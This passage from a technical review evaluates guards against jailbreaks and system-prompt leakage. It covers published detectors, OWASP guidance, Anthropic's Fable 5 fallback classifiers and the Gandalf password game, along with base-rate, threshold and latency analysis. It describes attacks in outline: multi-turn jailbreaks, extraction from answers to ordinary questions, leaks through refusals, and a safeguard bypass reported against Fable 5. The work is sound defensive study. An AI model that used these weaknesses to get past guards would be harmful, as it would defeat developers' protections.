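Huang and colleagues generated multi-turn attacks with ActorAttack, one of the methods that got past most guards in tests by Wang and colleagues. G-Guard correctly classified 76% of queries based on JailbreakBench and 96% of those based on questions written by ChatGPT. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which were given only the user's side of the conversation, detected almost no attacks. G-Guard also classified every HarmBench query correctly, but that set seems to have contained only harmful queries, so a guard that flagged everything would have done as well.

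The graph alone contributed little on JailbreakBench. Without the labelled example, accuracy was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The example raised accuracy to 76%, but Huang and colleagues drew their example database from HarmBench, JailbreakBench and questions written by GPT-4o, and they expanded questions from the same kinds of sources into the test conversations. They do not mention removing the original test questions from the database, so G-Guard may sometimes have retrieved the question a test conversation was based on, along with the correct label. Even with the example, G-Guard's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 26% of benign queries.

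Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard on jailbreaks. It caught 93.7% of them, no better than LLM Guard, and flagged 10.1% of benign queries. They report that AdvGuard greatly outperformed Prompt Guard, which by their account flagged 99.1% of benign queries and 11.3% of attacks. Those figures make sense only if someone swapped the labels. Reversing them gives Prompt Guard a false positive rate of 0.9% and a recall of 88.8%, which many developers would prefer to AdvGuard's result.

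### Checking answers instead of queries

A guard that reads only queries can't detect leakage caused by an ordinary question. If a user asks an assistant what it can do, a truthful answer reveals something about the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues tested an attack that reconstructs system prompts from answers to such questions, which honest users also ask.

PromptKeeper checks the answer for leakage. While the target generates an answer, the defence records the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. It then calculates how likely that average is under two reference distributions, one from answers generated with the system prompt and one from answers generated without it. If the answer does not look sufficiently like one generated without the system prompt, PromptKeeper generates a new answer with a harmless dummy prompt of similar length.

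The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B with 79 real system prompts. The scores are word-level F1, in percent, between the attacker's text and the real prompt. The query filter was GPT-3.5, which Jiang and colleagues instructed to find and rewrite suspicious queries.

| Defence | Adversarial queries | Ordinary queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.6 |
| Query filter | 48.8 | 31.9 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 24.5 |
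| No system prompt at all | 12.6 | 22.0 |

The last row shows how much overlap occurs when there is nothing to leak. PromptKeeper came close to that level against both attacks, while the query filter barely helped. Jiang and colleagues conclude that input-based defences are inherently limited. Their conclusion is right for ordinary questions, but their filter is a weak example of how such defences handle adversarial ones. It rewrote queries instead of blocking them, and in one case it removed an instruction to ignore earlier text but kept the request to process that text. A token-level mask could fail in the same way.

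Unlike a prompt-only guard, PromptKeeper needs the system prompt and the probability of every token in the answer, which closed APIs often do not provide. It may also replace too many answers. By default, it accepts an answer only if the result would occur for at most 5% of answers generated with the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues estimate the distribution of results from answers to ordinary questions, so the rule as described would replace about 95% of such answers. They report that the application still followed its instructions well, so their code may differ from the description.

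They also found that refusals can leak information. In one experiment, an email assistant had a secret limit of 100 words, and a version of PromptKeeper returned nothing whenever it detected a leak. An attacker could guess the limit and infer from an empty response that the guess was close. Generating a replacement answer instead removed this signal.

AdvGuard's refusals do not have this weakness, even though it uses a fixed denial message. It decides from the queries alone, which the attacker already knows, so a refusal reveals nothing about the system prompt. The same is true of any guard that reads only the queries, though its refusals can still reveal something about the guard itself.

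### System prompts without secrets

In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords and access rules belong in systems that the model cannot read or override. Even if the exact text never leaks, attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application.

One of OWASP's examples is a banking chatbot whose system prompt sets a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If only the model enforces the limit, an attacker who learns of it may get the model to ignore it. If the bank's software rejects transactions over the limit, a leaked prompt reveals the limit but does not help anyone exceed it.

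In the 2026 edition, OWASP renamed the risk "Hidden Context Exposure" and broadened it to include tool descriptions and retrieved documents, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Invicti. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers can discover all of this material, and it describes exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks more effective.

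This is good advice for passwords and permissions, and AdvGuard's results don't justify ignoring it. A 1% leakage rate is far too high for a password that works for anyone who has it. But the advice doesn't help a developer whose instructions are themselves valuable. The model has to read those instructions to follow them, so the developer can't move them elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues point out that the only way to keep a system prompt perfectly private is not to give it to the model. Making extraction slower and less complete therefore has some commercial value for such a developer.

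Detection may also give early warning. Someone who spends an hour trying to extract a system prompt may be preparing another attack, and a moderator could review the session before that attack happens. Nayan and colleagues did not test whether extraction attempts predict later attacks, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

Removing the secrets also lowers c, the harm of a leak relative to a false alarm, and so raises the threshold for blocking, 1/(1 + c). With a password in the system prompt, c might be 100, and a 1% chance of an attack would be enough to justify blocking. Without any secrets, c might be 0.1, and the chance would need to be about 91%. The developer would then do better to log most suspicious queries and answer them, so that honest users still get a response.

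## Observations from deployed guards and real traffic

Whether a developer should block a suspicious prompt or only log it depends on how likely the prompt is to be an attack. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to that likelihood because many test sets contain about as many attacks as benign prompts, while attacks are probably much rarer in most live applications.

### When attacks are rare

When Forough and colleagues tested GuardNet on financial news, it caught every PLeak attack but wrongly flagged about 10.7% of benign prompts, a figure that assumes equal numbers of attack and benign prompts.

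Suppose an application receives 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are attacks. GuardNet would catch all 100 attacks, but it would also flag 10.7% of the 9,900 benign prompts, or about 1,063. Precision would fall to 100/1,163, about 9%. In general,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F),

where π is the base rate (the share of traffic that is adversarial), R is recall and F is the false positive rate. The table applies this formula to GuardNet on both PLeak datasets. It also includes Prompt Guard 2, using its 97.5% recall at a 1% false positive rate on Meta's private benchmark.

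| Share of traffic that is adversarial | GuardNet, financial news (F = 10.7%) | GuardNet, film reviews (F = 2.1%) | Prompt Guard 2 (F = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 51% | 84% | 92% |
| 1% | 9% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |

The 1% base rate is only an assumption. A public chatbot probably attracts more attacks than an internal company tool. Developers can estimate their own rate by reviewing a random sample of prompts.

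The false positive rates may also change in use, since the benign PLeak prompts were unlike most users' queries. On real conversations from WildChat, Nayan and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 18.3% for AdvGuard's first-stage classifier. At that rate, if 1% of prompts were attacks and the classifier caught 69% of them, fewer than 4% of its flags would be correct.

When 1% of prompts are attacks, even a guard that catches every attack needs a false positive rate of about 1% for half its flags to be correct, and about 0.11% for 90% of them to be correct. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts has a 37% chance of making no errors on a test set of 100 benign prompts, so a perfect result on such a small set is weak evidence of high precision in use.

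### Scores and thresholds

A classifier's score is also hard to interpret when attacks are rare. Suppose a developer trains a guard on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, and its scores are accurate probabilities for that mix. To find the odds that a prompt with score s is an attack in real traffic, the developer has to correct for the base rate:

real odds = s/(1 − s) × π/(1 − π).

For a score of 0.95, the first factor is 19. At a base rate of 1%, the second is 1/99, so the odds of an attack are 0.19 and the probability is 16%. At the same base rate, a score of 0.5 means a probability of 1%, so blocking at 0.5 would make sense only if a missed attack did at least 99 times as much harm as a false alarm.

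In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, a post written with Hamel Husain, Saha (2026) warns that people often leave the threshold at 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. The post is about using decision models, which companies sell as fast and cheap classifiers, to evaluate AI systems, but the warning applies equally to guards.

The best threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged prompt. If a missed attack is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking a user, the developer should block when the probability of an attack exceeds 10%, which corresponds to a score of 0.92. If a milder response stops the attack just as well but does a fifth as much harm to an honest user, the ratio rises from 9 to 45. The best threshold then falls to 0.69, so the same classifier can catch more attacks without retraining.

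### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Anthropic used a milder response of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the flagged requests, and the user receives a notice, so users flagged by mistake still get an answer.

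Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as detecting harmful outputs as well as harmful requests, so they are not prompt-only guards. They also react to the subject of a request, whether or not it contains a jailbreak. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though it later received a normal answer.

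Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, one of the few public figures from a live product. The figure includes real attacks and subjects that Anthropic chose to restrict, so it is not a false positive rate. It also counts sessions rather than requests. If every session had ten requests and the flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests. A biologist would also have seen far more flags than a novelist, which the average does not show.

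Anthropic deliberately chose a low threshold, so its classifiers flag some requests that are probably benign in order to miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this a "safety margin". The margin grew after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledges that the new classifier flags more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

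A weaker model is a good fallback only when the harm depends on the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic worries about hacking skills that Opus 4.8 lacks. In prompt leaking, the weaker model would need the same system prompt to do the same job, so it could leak the same text, perhaps more easily. A developer could send flagged queries to a model without the system prompt, but that model would answer as a general chatbot. Anthropic notes in its support pages that it blocks some requests outright instead of using the fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

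Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' data. It said it did this to detect attacks that extend over many requests and to find and reduce false positives. A guard that judges each prompt and then discards it can do neither, but some customers may not accept the loss of privacy from storing prompts.

### What players of Gandalf did

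The password game Gandalf has produced one large public record of people attacking a live defence. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues ran a randomised version of the game for about five weeks in late 2024. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in 36,286 sessions, where a session is one player's attempt at one level.

Each player faced one of three OpenAI models in one of three roles: a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot restricted to certain topics. The first level had no defence, and the second had a short instruction to protect the password. The next three, in random order, had these defences:

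- A filter that blocked messages or answers containing certain strings, such as "password".
- A second call to the language model, which read both the message and the answer and judged whether the user was malicious.
- A longer and stricter system prompt.

The last level combined all three. None of these is a trained prompt-only guard, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well such guards work. It is more useful as evidence of how attackers behave and how defences affect other users.

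The sessions averaged only 7.7 prompts. AdvGuard's session stages do nothing until there are 30 linked queries, so they would not have acted in a typical session. The average includes the easy first levels, where many players presumably succeeded quickly, and some sessions were surely much longer. Still, a session-level guard that requires a long history would miss many attackers of this kind.

Different defences caught different attacks. When Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompt of each session to all three middle levels, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three defences. The level that combined the defences was much harder. Players who reached it had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them won, depending on the role. Blocking a prompt whenever any defence flags it also adds up the false positives, and the best rule for combining the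 three defences was often less strict.

Players also solved fewer levels when the model had a narrower role. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, they solved an average of 1.50 levels against the general chatbot, 1.12 against the topic chatbot and 1.01 against the summariser. Restricting an application to one task may therefore protect it even without a guard.

### How defences affected ordinary users

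Pfister and colleagues measured how defences affect honest users with 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 harmless prompts they wrote to resemble attacks. Most defences let through very different shares of the two sets. As with NotInject, the false positive rate depended heavily on which benign prompts the researchers chose.

Some defences changed the answers without blocking anything. A model with the strict system prompt gave noticeably shorter answers than an undefended model, and their content differed. The short instruction had a smaller effect. This is weak evidence of lower quality, since a shorter answer can be just as good, but it is a side effect that a count of refusals would miss. A separate prompt-only guard doesn't have this side effect on the prompts it passes, because the target model receives the same text as it would without the guard.

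To weigh security against usability, Pfister and colleagues propose maximising

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR,

where Q is the share of attackers who never succeed, R is the share of honest sessions with no blocked prompt, and λ is the weight on usability. Counting sessions matters because false alarms accumulate. A guard that wrongly flags 2.1% of prompts, independently of one another, would interrupt about 19% of ten-prompt sessions, and one that flags 10.7% would interrupt 68%. However, the formula does not include the base rate. The developer has to choose λ with the numbers of attackers and honest users in mind, or a few attackers may count as much as thousands of customers.

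### Blocking a session after several flags

Pfister and colleagues also tested a rule that ends a session after a fixed number of flags. With the combined defence and a limit of three flags, the rule stopped 75% of the attacks that no defence had detected individually. It works because many attackers trigger several flags before they find a prompt that gets through. The rule needs only a counter, whereas AdvGuard needs a graph and a measure of similarity between queries.

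The rule can also protect honest users better than ending the session at the first flag. The table shows the chance that a user who sends 20 benign prompts loses the session, assuming false alarms are independent.

| False positive rate per prompt | Session ends at the first flag | Session ends at the third flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 90% | 36% |
| 2.1% | 35% | 0.8% |

At 2.1%, the third-flag rule would rarely affect an honest user, but false alarms are probably not independent. A security engineer who asks about attacks all day will trigger many more flags than the average user, so most of the harm would fall on a few people.

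The 75% figure comes from a simulation based on recorded sessions. Pfister and colleagues did not observe how players would respond to losing a session, and a real attacker might open another account. They built honest sessions of the same lengths as attackers' sessions by drawing repeatedly from the 60 borderline prompts. This probably overstates the harm to most users, who send few such prompts.

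### How far players resemble attackers

Gandalf's human players revise their prompts after each reply, which makes their attacks more varied than most automated ones. But the game makes attacking unusually easy. The level description hints at the defence, and the player can confirm success by entering the password. Someone who extracts a system prompt from a real application often can't tell whether the text is complete or even genuine. Players also risk nothing, while someone attacking a real application might lose a paid account.

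In other respects, players may be less dangerous than real attackers. Most presumably play for fun and stop when they get bored, whereas someone who expects to profit may persist for days or use automated tools. A password is a single short secret, unlike a long system prompt or a harmful answer. Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow task limits how far the results generalise. They work at Lakera, which sells guards and so has an interest in evidence that applications need several layers of defence.

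The Gandalf data don't measure the base rate of attacks, because every player is an attacker. A developer can use the prompts to estimate recall on password extraction, but needs benign prompts from the application itself to estimate precision.

### Adapting a guard to one application

Meta recommends further training Prompt Guard 2 on application-specific data. If a bank's customers often ask how to override a card limit, the bank can train the classifier to label such questions benign. The bank's own logs are a convenient source of examples, but some of the prompts in them will be attacks. If the bank labels all the traffic benign and 1% of it is adversarial, the classifier learns to pass some of the attacks that the application receives. A moderator can reduce this problem by checking the prompts that the existing guard scores highest.

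Prompt Guard 2 also drops its predecessor's separate "injection" label and classifies text only as benign or malicious. This removes a distinction that can be hard to draw from wording alone, but it means developers can't use the label to treat a malicious user differently from a malicious document. Developers can usually tell where each text came from, so they can scan messages and documents separately and choose the response accordingly.

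Developers often run such a classifier inside a larger framework. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) describes a framework in which a "rail" is, at its simplest, any function that returns a yes-or-no decision about a text. Red Hat, a software company, develops and supports this framework with the chip maker NVIDIA.

In October 2026, Red Hat published the article *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril et al., 2026), which compares a family of decision models called Jev with Red Hat's own guardrails on performance, cost and latency. Red Hat has a commercial interest in the outcome, so a developer choosing between them should repeat the comparison on their application's own prompts.

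### Latency

GuardNet's speed depends strongly on prompt length. Forough and colleagues ran it and the two baselines on one Quadro RTX 5000, a workstation graphics card with 16 GB of memory. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Guard | Film reviews with PLeak | Financial news with PLeak | LLM-Fuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardNet, prompt level | 39 | 52 | 789 |
| GuardNet, token level | 38 | 52 | 727 |
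| TextDefense, prompt level | 8 | 8 | 13 |
| Dynamic Attention, token level | 21 | 23 | 39 |

A 50-millisecond delay is hard to notice in a chat, but most users would notice a delay of 789 milliseconds. GuardNet was about 60 times slower than TextDefense on LLM-Fuzzer prompts, although TextDefense detected them too poorly to be useful.

Forough and colleagues give no combined time for GuardNet's two stages. Adding the prompt-level and token-level times would probably overstate the total, because the guard computes the graph and Longformer vectors only once for both stages. Both measurements probably include this shared work, because the token network's times are slightly shorter even though it has more layers and attention heads than the prompt network and should take longer by itself. If the shared work accounts for most of both times, a flagged LLM-Fuzzer prompt would take little more than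 0.8 seconds in total. If the measurements exclude the shared work, the total would be at least 1.5 seconds.

The token stage adds little to the average delay because it runs only on flagged prompts. With GuardNet's error rates on financial news and a base rate of 1%, it would run on about 12% of prompts. Even if its time were added to the prompt stage's, the average would rise only from 52 to 58 milliseconds.

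AdvGuard averaged 33 milliseconds per query over 1,000 consecutive queries, with a sequence length of 512. One query in 20 took more than 54.7 milliseconds, and one in 100 took more than 98.9. Nayan and colleagues used much more powerful hardware (H100 and A100 data centre cards), so these figures do not show that AdvGuard is more efficient than GuardNet.

Nayan and colleagues also report that AdvGuard processes 21.9 queries per second, compared with 35 to 39 for Prompt Guard 2 and LLM Guard. At its reported latency of 33 milliseconds per query, AdvGuard should process about 30 queries per second if it handles them one at a time. A rate of 21.9 implies 46 milliseconds per query, so the latency measurement may leave out some of the work. Throughput is therefore the safer figure for planning capacity.

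### Cost

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, points out in a guide to guardrail models produced with NVIDIA that blocking a prompt early saves the cost of running the main system. The saving is small when attacks are rare, because the guard must process every prompt but blocks only a few.

For example, Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At 500 tokens of each per query, 10,000 queries cost $300, and blocking the 1% that are attacks saves at most $3. AdvGuard can process 10,000 queries in under eight minutes, which costs about $0.38 on a card that rents for $3 an hour. The guard would therefore pay for itself if the card were always busy. If the target model cost a tenth as much, the guard would save at most $0.30, which is less than it costs to run. The actual savings would be smaller in both cases, because the target refuses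 many attacks in a sentence or two.

For most applications, computing costs are therefore a minor reason to choose one small classifier over another. At 10,000 prompts a day and a base rate of 1%, GuardNet would wrongly flag about 850 more prompts a day at the higher of its two false positive rates than at the lower. Reviewing those at one minute each would take a moderator about 14 hours.

### Masks in live products

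There appear to be no public data on how well token-level masking of attacks works in a deployed product. Some products remove parts of a text for other purposes. Red Hat's *Secure Model Inference with F5 AI Guardrails* demonstrates a system that blocks prompt injections but can either block or redact personal data, such as credit card numbers. Personal data are better suited to redaction than attacks are, because they often have a recognisable format and the surrounding text usually still makes sense without them.

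Low base rates are a particular problem for masks. If 1% of prompts are attacks and GuardNet has the error rates it had on financial news, 91% of the prompts that reach its token stage are benign. The token stage should mask nothing in these prompts, but how much of their text it would remove is unknown.

An operator could measure this without risk to users by having the guard mask flagged prompts in a copy of the traffic. Moderators would pick out the benign prompts, and the operator would compare the target's answers to the original and masked versions. If the answers were mostly the same, masking would be a much milder response than blocking, and the developer could set a lower threshold. If they often differed, masking would give users answers to questions they had not asked, which could be worse than an open refusal.
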